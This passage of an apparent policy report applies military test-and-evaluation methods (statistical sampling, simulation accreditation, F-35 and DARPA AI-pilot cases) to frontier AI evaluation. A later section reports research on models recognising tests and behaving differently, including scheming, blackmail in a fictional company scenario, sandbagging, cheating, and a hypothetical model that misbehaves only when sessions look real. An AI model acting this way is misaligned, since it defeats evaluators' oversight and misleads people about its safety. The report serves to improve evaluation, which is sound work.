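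A covering array solves this problem with a set of trials in which every pair of levels from different factors appears together at least once. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, for a total of 405. Changing one factor at a time covers only 225 of them. A well-chosen set of 15 trials, each testing 45 combinations, covers all 405. The Pentagon's manual includes this approach, called combinatorial testing, among the methods testers can base their plans on.

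The 15 trials cover every pair of levels but not every combination of three, because any three factors have 27 combinations of levels and 15 trials must miss at least 12 of them. A covering array also suits a language model less well than ordinary software, because a language model may fail only some of the times the fault's conditions occur, while ordinary software fails every time. If the assistant misreads half of all poorly scanned tables, a single trial with such a table has an even chance of missing the problem.

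Testers therefore need to repeat trials, and they can decide how many times by calculating statistical power, the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. A balanced plan, in which every pair appears equally often, takes 27 trials for these ten factors. Repeating it ten times with different questions gives 270 runs, 90 at each level of every factor. If the runs are independent and the assistant succeeds on 80% of digital files and 60% of poor scans, the test has about an 85% chance of finding a significant difference. If the true rates are 80% and 70%, the chance falls to about one in three.

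The same calculation explains why Epoch could not settle whether a leak had helped GPT-5.4 Pro. In the easier tiers, it compared 237 problems with 53. If the model's true success rates were 50% and 40%, a comparison of that size would find a significant difference only about a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of finding one, Epoch would have needed about 390 problems in each group, more than the whole benchmark contains.

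Adding data does not help if it repeats the same conditions. Freeman and colleagues showed this with CODEX, a tool that measures what share of the possible pairs of settings a dataset contains. They generated two sets of 1.1 million radio signals. One contained every pair, while the other, drawn from narrower ranges of settings, contained only 17.5% of them. In a related experiment, a model did worse on signals whose combinations of settings were missing from its training data.

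The manual suggests similar measures as criteria for an adequate test. They are only partly usable for frontier models. An evaluator can check how well a set of questions covers a list of factors, but cannot easily compare the questions with training data that the developer keeps private and nobody has labelled by factor.

### How many clean trials are enough

Testers often want to know whether a failure is rare enough to accept. Suppose that a model has completed every one of n independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

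p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model completes 30 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 9.5%, so it might still fail almost one time in ten. To show at the same confidence level that the rate is below 1%, testers need 299 trials without a failure. The required number of trials grows roughly tenfold each time the target rate falls tenfold.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
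|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

These figures allow no failures. A plan that permits one failure needs 473 trials to show a failure rate below 1%. Testers must choose the plan before they start. If they run 299 trials, see a failure and only then decide to continue, the calculation does not account for the model's second chance to pass.

### When repeated runs count for less

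The formula assumes that each trial provides new information. O'Brien points out that testers of language models often break this assumption. For example, they may leave earlier questions in the conversation, where they can influence later answers. Starting each trial with an empty conversation prevents that. Repeated tasks are harder to deal with, because a model that handles a task well once will probably do so again.

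Suppose an evaluator reports 300 clean runs, made up of 30 tasks that the model attempted ten times each. Treating them as 300 independent trials gives an upper bound of about 1%. But suppose the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5, on a scale where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they always agree. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of grouping with the design effect, which for groups of m runs and a correlation of ρ is:

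1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5

Dividing 300 by 5.5 gives an effective sample of about 55. With that sample, the formula for clean trials gives an upper bound of about 5.3%, more than five times the original figure. If the correlation were 1, the repeats would add no information, and the evaluator would effectively have 30 trials and a bound of 9.5%.

This is an approximation, because the design effect describes how grouping makes an average less certain, and a record with no failures is an extreme case. The evaluator also cannot estimate the correlation from such a record, because every run had the same result. They have to estimate it from earlier tests in which some runs failed, or report the bound for several plausible values.

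It is usually better to use the runs to cover more tasks. With 150 tasks and two attempts each, the same correlation gives an effective sample of 200 and a bound of about 1.5%. Repeats still help show whether a model is consistent, which matters to users who ask the same question more than once. In either case, the bound applies only to conditions like those in the test, so 300 clean runs on short programming tasks are very weak evidence about performance on long ones.

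Scoring adds its own errors. Evaluators often use a second language model as a judge, because people cannot read thousands of answers. O'Brien considers this reasonable for simple questions with one correct answer, but prefers a jury of experts for summaries and other tasks that require judgement. Scoring errors cause the most trouble when failures are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are real failures, and the judge catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the good runs. It will flag 585 runs, of which 495 are good. People need to check the flagged runs, along with a sample of the others to estimate how many failures the judge missed.

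### How well evaluators report uncertainty

Defence testers have long dealt with grouped results, because trials on the same day share the same weather and crew. They commonly use mixed-effects models, which estimate how much results vary both between and within groups. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* explains that even the simplest version can account for differences between days and let testers generalise beyond the few days of the trial. Benchmark results are grouped by task in the same way that trial results are grouped by day.

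*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) applied this family of methods to language models, estimating how difficult each question is and separating the sources of variation in the scores. According to NIST's announcement of the work, *New Report*, common ways of reporting benchmark results can hide assumptions and misstate the uncertainty.

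Scale's public results are better than many in this respect because each score has a margin of error. GPT-5.4's score is 59.1%, plus or minus 3.6 percentage points. The standard formula gives that margin for 731 independent tasks. But the tasks come in groups of 50 or more from the same software project, and Scale found that some models solved over half the tasks in certain projects, while no model solved a tenth in others. With 60 tasks per project and a correlation of only 0.05 between results within a project, the design effect would be about 4. The margin for predicting the model's score on other projects would then double to about seven points.

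Many evaluations have more basic gaps. NIST observes that they often do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement was valid. Its draft guidance on benchmarks was open for comment until March 2026, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, has also published a guide to good practice, but the guide omits how to interpret results, so an evaluator can follow it and still have no agreed way to decide what a score means for a release.

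At a minimum, an evaluator could report the number of distinct tasks, the number of attempts at each, and an interval that accounts for the grouping. None of this requires the developer's permission or any new science. Reporting these would discourage claims that one model is better than another because it scored two points higher.

### Where sampling stops working

These methods carry over to frontier models more easily than most of the Pentagon's other practices because they do not depend on a law, a test range or a known enemy. In some ways they suit a model better than a missile, since testers can run a model thousands of times, wipe its memory between trials, and recreate the same conditions exactly. Long tasks and trials with people are still expensive, so careful planning saves the most there.

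The choice of factors is a greater problem. Engineers know from long experience that heat, dust and vibration affect vehicles. General-purpose models have no comparable list, and O'Brien's is a starting point for one kind of system. Even for that kind of system, there are soon more possible factors than anyone can test. Some of them reflect weaknesses that researchers found in models from 2023 and may matter little for current ones. A covering array can include every pair of factors on the list and still miss a failure caused by a factor that isn't on it.

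Random sampling also becomes impractical when failures are very rare. Ruling out a failure rate of one in ten million would take about 30 million trials without a failure. When the concern is a rare kind of request, such as help with making a pathogen, testers can write the requests themselves. If the model responded safely to 299 independent requests of this kind, they could put its failure rate on them below 1%. That bound would apply only to requests like the ones they wrote, and an attacker could try others.

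## Live, virtual and constructive simulation

Testers cannot always create the conditions they want to sample. The US Air Force, for example, cannot practise against China's air defences and will not fire live missiles at its own pilots. Testers therefore combine real equipment with simulators and computer-generated forces in live, virtual and constructive (LVC) simulation.

In live simulation, real people operate real equipment, as when soldiers drive tanks on a training range. The Pentagon counts this as simulation because no enemy takes part, according to Breaking Defense. In virtual simulation, real people operate simulated equipment, as when a pilot uses a cockpit simulator. In constructive simulation, a computer simulates both the people and the equipment.

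One test can combine live, virtual and constructive simulation. Suppose the Air Force wants to know whether a pair of fighters can get past six enemy aircraft. One pilot flies a real fighter over California, the other sits in a simulator in another state, and a computer simulates the enemy. A network shares every aircraft's position many times a second, so the six enemy aircraft appear on both pilots' radar displays. When the live pilot fires, no missile leaves the aircraft. A computer calculates the missile's path and whether it hits. But the live pilot can't see the enemy through the canopy, so the method works better for long-range fights than for close ones.

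The Department of Defense manual *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) covers simulations whose results replace live data in operational tests. It allows simulation when testers cannot obtain the enemy's weapons, when a live event would be too large or dangerous, or when too few forces are available. In live-fire testing, engineers can simulate many more shots at a vehicle than they could afford to fire, although the dispute over the Bradley showed the danger of relying on models alone.

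Sandia National Laboratories' *LVC (Live-Virtual Constructive)* gives cost and security as further reasons to replace some real participants with simulated ones. An enemy can watch an open-air trial by satellite or record an aircraft's radar signals, so pilots have to leave some features switched off over a test range. They can use those features inside a secure building.

### How a simulation earns trust

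A simulation can look convincing and still be wrong, so the Department of Defense requires three checks. *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) defines these checks.

Verification checks whether the software matches its designers' description and specifications. If they specified a radar that detects a fighter at 100 kilometres and a programmer entered 100 miles, verification should find the error. Validation determines how accurately the simulation represents the real world for its intended use. A simulated radar that matches its specification would still be wrong if the real one reached only 80 kilometres. Accreditation is the official decision to accept the simulation for a specific purpose only.

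Users must define the purpose precisely, stating what kind of problem they want to solve, how they will run the simulation and what type of output they will take from it. A simulator accredited for comparing two ways of avoiding a radar may not be good enough to predict how many aircraft would survive a week of war. Testers who want to reuse it must review the earlier validation against the new purpose.

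Under the manual, the manager who develops a simulation must also verify and validate it, but the operational test agency decides whether to accredit it for operational tests. The agency sets its criteria at the start, including how much uncertainty it will accept, and these criteria help determine which live data the program must collect. The developers then predict the outcome of a live trial, compare the prediction with what happened and correct the simulation. They may not validate it with data they used to build it. This rule serves the same purpose as withholding an independent test dataset from a model's developer.

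Live trials never cover all the conditions that testers want to simulate. Where they lack live data, testers can apply physical laws, compare the simulation with a more detailed one or ask experts, but they have to report the limitations. Sometimes these methods aren't enough, and the simulation can't be accredited for those conditions. Testers can't run trials against real enemy forces, so the simulated enemy depends heavily on good intelligence. The Defense Intelligence Agency makes the final decision on whether simulated foreign forces are accurate.

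The manual also distinguishes random error from systematic error. If a simulated missile hits on some runs and misses on others, more runs will give a better estimate of its average hit rate. But if the simulation overstates the range of every radar by 10%, every run will contain that error, so more runs will make the average more precise but no more accurate.

### The F-35's four-year wait

Validating a simulation can take longer than the test it supports, as it did for the F-35 fighter. In the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE), pilots sit in networked simulators and fight computer-generated opponents. The F-35's operational test plan required 64 JSE missions against modern enemy weapons in realistic numbers, according to DOT&E.

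Defense Daily reported that the program had taken over work on the simulator from Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's manufacturer. Formal operational testing began in 2018, and the Pentagon planned to decide on full-rate production in December 2019. In October 2019 it postponed the decision by up to 13 months because the simulator was not ready (Host, 2019). DOT&E then reported that the simulator would not be ready in 2020 either, making it more than three years late. DOT&E was also concerned that the program had moved the simulator to an office for training systems, because the simulator still had to be accurate enough for scored trials.

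Technical problems and the pandemic caused the delays, according to Breaking Defense's *F-35 program completes key combat simulations, could pave way for full-rate production* (2023). Defense News' *F-35 production decision won't come until end of fiscal 2023* reported that the team had finished only about half of the 88 work packages needed for verification, validation and accreditation. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* warned that newly discovered deficiencies could delay the trials beyond August 2023.

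In late 2022 the operational test team proposed a different approach. Its members joined the validation team and took over management of the whole simulator program. AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test agency, says this sped up accreditation. The executive committee for the F-35's operational test accredited the simulator on 1 September 2023, and pilots completed the last of the 64 missions on 21 September.

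This solution made the testers less independent, because they were now responsible for preparing a simulator whose accuracy they were supposed to judge, and they were under pressure after years of delay. DOT&E reported that the simulator also went into the trials with 65 known deficiencies against its requirements. That is not necessarily improper, because some deficiencies may not matter for the intended use, and the number alone does not show how serious they were. But readers of the results need the list of deficiencies as well as the accreditation decision.

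DOT&E sent its report in early 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production on 12 March, more than four years late. By then the program had delivered over 990 aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *At Last*, and the factory was already running near capacity. The wait therefore delayed the evidence much more than production. If the trials had exposed a serious fault, the program would have had to repair nearly a thousand jets.

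Still, DOT&E called the simulator critical to an adequate test because no open-air range could reproduce such a dense group of threats. But the simulator needs continual work because each new version of the F-35 requires matching simulator software. DOT&E later found that the program had contracted for only one delivery of this software beyond the next planned release, and considered this unacceptable.

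### AI pilots leave the simulator

The F-35's testers used a simulator to learn about an aircraft that was already flying. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) instead trained AI pilots in simulation and then put them in a real jet.

In August 2020, eight companies entered AI pilots in a tournament of simulated dogfights (close-range air combat). The winner, from Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. The AI stayed within the F-16's physical limits but did not have to follow Air Force training rules, such as never passing within 500 feet of another aircraft. It exploited habits the human pilot had formed under those rules. Aviation Today (2020) noted that the AI also had perfect information about both aircraft, which never happens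 in combat. The result showed that AI could win a simplified contest, but it was weak evidence of how AI would perform in a real fight.

In December 2022, AI agents from DARPA's program and a related Air Force program flew the X-62A, an F-16 modified for computer control, with a safety pilot on board. Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* describes 12 flights between 1 and 16 December. The real jet fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons. This worked even for close-range dogfights because the AI did not need to see its opponent through the canopy.

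DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulated results. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, a contractor's account, gives an example. The company's agents trained in millions of simulated dogfights a day. To be ready for live flight, an agent was supposed to win more than 90% of the fights it began in an attacking position and lose fewer than 10% of those it began on the defensive. But in early flights, test pilots found that the AI approached its target too aggressively when lining up a gunshot. They suggested a rule that tied its closing speed to its distance from the target. Engineers added the rule to the training, and the company says precision and safety improved immediately.

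Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described a more serious mismatch in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. He wrote that test pilots switched the AI off in response to many of the new manoeuvres that had excited its developers in simulation. DARPA was closer to the events but had an interest in presenting its program favourably. Shield AI's example makes Wallin's explanation at least partly plausible. The simulator had rewarded the AI for winning without fully accounting for what a person in the cockpit would accept.

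The teams could correct such problems quickly. Engineers switched algorithms in minutes, and the Air Force's team could use flight data to revise an agent and fly it again within hours. Using a full-sized jet also let DARPA skip a planned phase with smaller aircraft, which saved at least a year. By September 2023, the teams had made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base.

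That month the X-62A flew against a human pilot in a real F-16. It began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and then flew nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots did not have to take over during these dogfights, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). The Pentagon had not told DefenseScoop who won when the article came out.

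A later project, Have Remy, tried to prepare agents for the differences between simulation and flight. According to Aerospace America, students at the Air Force Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin in 2025 to train agents to evade missiles, using simple simulations with randomly varied conditions. An agent that copes with many slightly different versions of flight is more likely to cope with real flight. The best of several dozen agents moved on to more accurate simulations, and at least five flew the X-62A that autumn against simulated missiles.

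Most of the time the aircraft moved as the crew expected. Once, an agent banked right and pushed instead of banking left and pulling into a turn, and this lifted the crew out of their seats. The participants concluded that their training method had worked. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because they were judging their own project after about six flights.

The X-62A flights also left out much of what makes combat difficult. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a test pilot's paper, points out that the aircraft had no real-world sensors and did not face uncooperative opponents or a contested environment. The Air Force plans to add a radar, more computing power and modern networking, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Researchers could then test how AI agents handle imperfect information rather than positions that a computer supplies.

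### Simulated offices and networks

Evaluators of frontier models also build simulated environments. To test an agent, they may invent a company with emails, shared files and a computer network, and use another language model to play its customers or staff. The model under test is real, but everything around it is constructive. Evaluators therefore have to validate only the surroundings, which is an advantage over the F-35's testers, who also had to validate a software version of the aircraft.

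The simulated surroundings are hard to validate. A flight simulator's developers can compare it with real flights, but evaluators have no agreed set of real events to compare a fictional company with. The best candidates are records of how customers use earlier models. AI developers hold most of these records and have good privacy reasons not to share them. For the most worrying scenarios, such as an agent that finds out its employer plans to replace it, there may be almost no records.

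These environments have no established equivalent of accreditation. The organisation that builds an environment usually decides whether it is realistic enough, and may use it for purposes that need very different kinds of realism. Evaluators share software for running tests, which makes results easier to reproduce, but a reproducible test can still have little in common with real use.

An accreditation statement for a simulated office could be short. This hypothetical one covers a customer-service agent:

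| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Estimate how often the agent exceeds its permissions at firms with fewer than 200 staff |
| Not covered | Agents with administrator rights; users who deliberately attack the system |
| Real data for comparison | 2,000 sessions from a limited release, half of them withheld from the simulation's builders |
| What to compare | Length of sessions, software errors, requests for clarification, breaches of permissions |
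| Criterion set in advance | Simulated and real breach rates differ by no more than one percentage point |
| Who decides | An evaluator that built neither the agent nor the simulation |

Suppose the agent exceeds its permissions in 1% of 10,000 simulated sessions but in 3% of the 1,000 real sessions that the builders can see. The difference is more than three times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Running another 100,000 simulated sessions would not help, because the error is systematic. The builders might discover that real employees leave passwords in shared documents and the simulated employees never do. They could add passwords to the simulated documents, then compare the new simulated rate with the rate in the 1,000 withheld sessions.

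Even a successful comparison would apply mainly to agents like the one in the limited release. A more capable agent might explore parts of the fictional network that the earlier one never opened and find them empty. Evaluators would therefore have to review the environment again for each much stronger model, as military testers do for each new use.

This could be too slow for frontier developers, especially if it took nearly as long as validating the F-35's simulator. A faster approach is to use many simple tests and a few realistic ones. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) recommends combining evidence from models and scenarios of different fidelity, meaning how accurately they represent the system and its environment. An evaluator could run thousands of sessions in a basic office and a few hundred in a carefully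 validated one to see how far off the basic results are.

### When the test article can recognise a test

A missile cannot distinguish a test from a battle. The AI pilots in the X-62A received a simulated opponent's position as data, and nothing in their training would have led them to treat it differently from a real opponent's. Language models, however, are trained on a lot of text about AI, including accounts of how people test it, and they can often detect when a situation is artificial.

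The most systematic recent measurement is *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), by a team that included staff of the AI Security Institute. They collected 746 records of conversations and agents' work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models read the records and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether it came from a test suite or a live service. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because a question that works well for one may work badly for another. A record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

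The results are reported as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test record gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The twelve models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest tested model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than that company's older ones. The oldest Anthropic model tested was also from the company's smaller Haiku line, so age does not explain all of Anthropic's improvement. If the trend has continued, models released since then recognise tests more reliably.

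Tests of agents may be especially easy to recognise. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study by Needham and colleagues (2025), in which AUROC reached 0.95 for agents' work and 0.83 overall. Li and colleagues' own study used different records and questions, so the gap between the two studies' overall results does not measure progress.

These figures measure what a model can do when asked directly. In an ordinary test nobody asks, and the model must act before seeing the complete record. Li and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on what models would notice without prompting. But the results could also be too low, because a model might conceal that it recognises a test, and the researchers could not check for this. Their real records came from public sources and probably differ from any one company's traffic.

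### From recognition to different behaviour

A model's ability to recognise a test is a problem only if recognition changes the behaviour that evaluators want to measure. Students know when they are sitting a mathematics exam, and the exam can still measure their mathematical ability.

Some models write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet do this in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. They also cite figures from Anthropic's system card showing that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training. A model can also recognise a test without writing that down, so the absence of such remarks is not reassuring.

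There is also evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment with a fictional company in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed much more often when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was a test. This is only a correlation, and the scenarios that seemed most real to the model may have differed in other ways. Experiments that intervene inside a model provide stronger evidence. Li and colleagues cite several in which a model's safety-related behaviour changed when researchers suppressed or strengthened the internal signals associated with recognising a test.

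Models can also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2025) showed that language models can, when instructed, score badly on dangerous subjects and normally on others. This is little evidence of how often released models sandbag on their own. Other models have recognized that they were being tested and used that knowledge to cheat, which makes them look more capable than they are. A model may also misbehave because it concludes that a simulated action has no consequences, and some models have mistaken real systems for simulated ones.

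An evaluator cannot correct for a model's recognition that it is being tested by adding a fixed margin to every result, because recognition can distort results in different directions. Good behaviour in a test may overstate how safe the model is, sandbagging understates its ability, and reckless behaviour in an obvious simulation may make it look more dangerous than it would be in practice.

In military testing, people game the tests, as in the dispute over the Bradley. Soldiers also know they are in a trial and may follow procedures more carefully than usual. The armed forces' rules against gaming work because observers can watch people prepare a test. When a model adjusts its own behaviour during a test, its developer may have done nothing dishonest, and an observer would see nothing unusual.

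How much this matters depends on how a model would use its suspicion. Suppose a model labels 80% of tests correctly and mistakes 20% of real sessions for tests, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.80. If it behaved well only when it suspected a test, it would misbehave in one test out of five, and evaluators would soon notice. A more cautious model with the same AUROC might misbehave only when a session looked unmistakably real, and it could pass every test if none looked that real. Evaluators therefore need to know how their most realistic tests compare with the most obviously real sessions, which an average over all records does not show.

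### Making tests harder to recognise

The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic, and some of the changes are easy. Evaluators can remove explicit references to scoring, give fictional companies untidy files, and have simulated customers make typing errors. They can then ask several models which sessions look like tests and revise those sessions. On a group of current benchmarks, three of the most advanced models in Li and colleagues' study gave test records an average score above 0.83 out of 1 for looking like tests.

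Realistic tasks alone are not enough to make a test look like real use. Models classified GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, differently because its tasks resembled real jobs but the surrounding text contained signs of an evaluation. GPT-5.4 more often relied on the task, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more often relied on the signs. Removing those signs might therefore make the test look real to some models but not others. Evaluators who revise a test until one model stops recognising it may have found changes that work only on that model, so they should check the result with models they did not use for the revisions.

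Evaluators can make tests only so realistic. A test of whether a model would help with a biological attack cannot include a real laboratory and a real attacker, and a developer cannot give an agent control of a real power station to test it. Better models will probably also detect smaller inconsistencies. Realism can reduce how often models detect that they are being tested, but evaluators should not assume that it eliminates detection.

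### Using real sessions

Evaluators can start from a real situation instead of inventing one. OpenAI researchers proposed taking a real conversation, removing the assistant's last reply and having a new model write a replacement. Everything before that reply comes from real use, so there are no fictional customers for the model to detect.

Li and colleagues tried a version of this method and found that the original conversation carried traces of the model that produced it, which affected whether other models judged it to be real. Claude's conversations generally looked more like real use than those of GPT or Gemini models, whichever model was judging. The difference remained even after the researchers removed and regenerated the last nine messages. Evaluators should therefore start from conversations with models of the same family where they can, especially when comparing how well different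 models recognise tests, since the choice of conversations can change the ranking.

The method is also easier to use for chat than for agents. Evaluators can replace a reply in a chat without affecting anyone, but an agent that takes a different step from its predecessor needs a network that responds to that step. Evaluators then have to simulate the customer's database, which reintroduces the artificial details. Like a mission profile, a sample of ordinary conversations tends to miss rare dangerous requests. Outside evaluators would also need access to private conversations, with names and other personal details removed.

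### Comparing predictions with behaviour after release

Evaluators can use the military's cycle of predicting, testing and correcting even if they cannot make a test indistinguishable from real use. Before release, an evaluator would record how often it expects the model to do something, such as exceed its permissions. After release, it would measure how often the model does so in real use. If the rates agree, the test environment gains some credibility for predicting that behaviour. If they differ, either the environment is flawed or the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

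For example, a simulated test might predict one breach in every 1,000 sessions. A random sample of 10,000 real sessions should then contain about ten. If the prediction were right, the chance of finding 20 or more would be less than 1%, so that result would be a good reason to distrust the test.

Comparing breach rates in simulation and real use requires counting breaches the same way in both. Reviewers can see every action in a simulated office, but may have only part of the record from a customer's network. They could therefore miss breaches there and wrongly conclude that the model behaves better in real use than in tests. Inserting known breaches into the records would show what share the reviewers catch. A model may also behave well in real sessions because it detects monitoring, in which case agreement between the two rates would be weaker evidence than it seems.

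Developers get the evidence only after people have started using the model, too late to prevent the first failures. A limited release to a few customers would reduce the damage and supply the live data that accreditation needs. Developers already hold usage records for earlier models, so they could begin by checking how well their old tests predicted how those models behaved in use. Li and colleagues also recommend reporting how easily a model can recognise a test alongside the test's results. A buyer could then give less weight to a clean result if the model could easily have recognised the test.

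## Emergent behaviour and systems that change after approval

A test result describes one version of a system under conditions the testers chose. In service, the system may do something nobody thought to test for. It may also change after testing, because its developer updates it or because it learns from what it encounters. The Department of Defense's manual 5000.101 (December 2024), on operational and live-fire testing of AI, has rules for both problems.

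The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or other advanced types of AI, including the frontier models that the Pentagon uses. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because testers have the most mature procedures for it. The department said it would update the manual when procedures for the other types matured, but gave no date. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed the original version without changes in July 2026.

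### What the manual requires

The manual defines emergent behaviour as unexpected patterns or actions that arise from interactions between simple components of a complex AI system, and that nobody explicitly programmed. Nobody explicitly programs most of what a trained model does, so the definition depends mainly on whether the behaviour is unexpected. Testers can judge that only if somebody has written down the expected behaviour.

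Suppose a drone has two AI models. One detects tanks in the camera image, and the other steers the drone towards sightings that the first scores as uncertain. A tractor in a farmyard gets a slightly different uncertain score from every angle, so the drone circles it until the battery runs low and never searches the next valley. Both models meet their specifications, but their interaction causes the failure.

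Testers must characterise and record any emergent behaviour that appears as the system learns from its inputs. The test plan must state when and how often the developer trains the models, including during the test, because a model that keeps learning through a week of trials is a different test article by the end. Training twice on the same data can produce two different models, and compressing a model to fit a smaller computer may change its behaviour, so testers must allow for both.

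Other duties continue after the system reaches the troops. The program manager must define the criteria that trigger further testing. A monitoring plan must identify changes in the design or environment that may require more tests, such as a new sensor or data feed. Testers must make it possible to detect data drift promptly. Drift occurs when the inputs in service start to differ from the training data, as when drones trained on summer pictures begin flying over snow. Testers must also support safeguards for the fielded system, such as automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

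Returning to an earlier version helps if an update caused the problem, but not if the enemy has adopted new camouflage, because the old version would probably miss the tanks too. The manual also lets each program choose its own triggers, and a program manager who would have to pay for a retest and explain the delay has a reason to set them high.

*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October GAO review in which officials said that AI weapons and projects did not always adhere closely to the Pentagon's own AI guidelines. The projects GAO surveyed included target recognition.

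Records of surprises are more useful if programs share them, since a team that sees a strange failure only once may dismiss it. A Senate committee has approved text that would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The text would also make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that covered systems work as expected against adaptive enemies. However, the Pentagon's budget request would cut DOT&E's funding by two-thirds.

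### Searching for behaviour nobody specified

Testers cannot write a test for a behaviour they have not imagined, but they can search for unexpected behaviour with methods that rely less on imagining it first. The manual names several such methods from software engineering.

Fuzz testing feeds a system many random or malformed inputs. For the software agent that fixes reported bugs, testers might cut files off halfway, scramble error messages or return nonsense from a tool the agent relies on. CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, warns in its training slides that tiny and sometimes undetectable changes in an input can alter the output. Fuzz testing is a reasonable way to look for this sensitivity.

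Fuzzing works best when failure is obvious, as when a program crashes. An agent given a garbled bug report is more likely to produce a plausible but wrong fix than to crash, and somebody then has to spot the error. Random inputs also rarely trigger a fault that depends on one specific value. If only one of about 1.7 million possible four-character codes triggers the fault, a tester who tries 100,000 random codes has about a 6% chance of finding it.

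Combinatorial testing is more systematic and covers every pair of conditions in relatively few trials. It relies on engineers' experience that a single condition or a combination of a few triggers most software faults. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has validated this premise for AI agents, which use a model to pursue a goal through many steps with tools and memory.

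In differential testing, testers give the same input to several similar systems and investigate when the answers differ. They don't need to know the right answer, which is an advantage for open-ended tasks, but they will miss any error that all the systems share. Suppose that two models each answer 10% of questions wrongly. If both give the same wrong answer to 1% of questions, comparing them exposes 90% of each model's errors, but if they do so on 6% of questions, it exposes only 40%. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may well share errors. Differences can also be harmless, as when two models fix the same bug in different but correct ways.

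Testers can also break parts of a system on purpose, often in simulation, by cutting a data link or making one component send a false report, and watch how the rest responds. This lets them study failures that would be too dangerous to wait for in service, but they still have to think of what to break. Lists of past failures can help. Richard and colleagues suggest working through a published taxonomy of 14 ways teams of AI agents fail, such as agents misunderstanding one another or accepting unfinished work.

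Some behaviour appears only when the whole system runs. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker got unsafe output from each of two models less than 3% of the time, but succeeded 43% of the time by using the two together. Testing each model separately would have been badly misleading. But whole-system tests are expensive, and it can be hard to find which component caused a failure. The effects may also be too small to detect. The reported effects of seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating AI agents were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

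All these methods produce unusual behaviour that somebody has to judge, and it isn't always bad. For example, an agent may surprise its testers by finding a faster route to a good fix.

### Eight assumptions about the test article

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing. Richard and colleagues examined what such testing could show.

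The researchers screened 26 documents on testing AI and autonomous systems, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They counted a practice only if the document specified what testers examine, at which stage and against what criterion. They then looked at what each method assumes about the system being tested, found eight assumptions, and argue that AI agents weaken all of them.

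| What testers assume | Why AI agents weaken the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can sort behaviour into classes and sample each class | Agents combine tools into new actions, and actions that look alike can have very different consequences |
| They can specify the inputs in advance | Agents decide which sources to consult as they work |
| The connected systems and tools stay the same | Agents can gain tools and helper agents after approval |
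| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory can carry over between runs |
| Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | Memory can change an agent's behaviour while its version number stays the same |
| The objective is fixed | Agents break goals into smaller ones and change the order |
| Parts behave in the assembled system as they did alone | One agent's output, often in ordinary language, becomes another's input |
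| A person can supervise the system | Agents work fast, change over time and may produce more decisions than staff can check |

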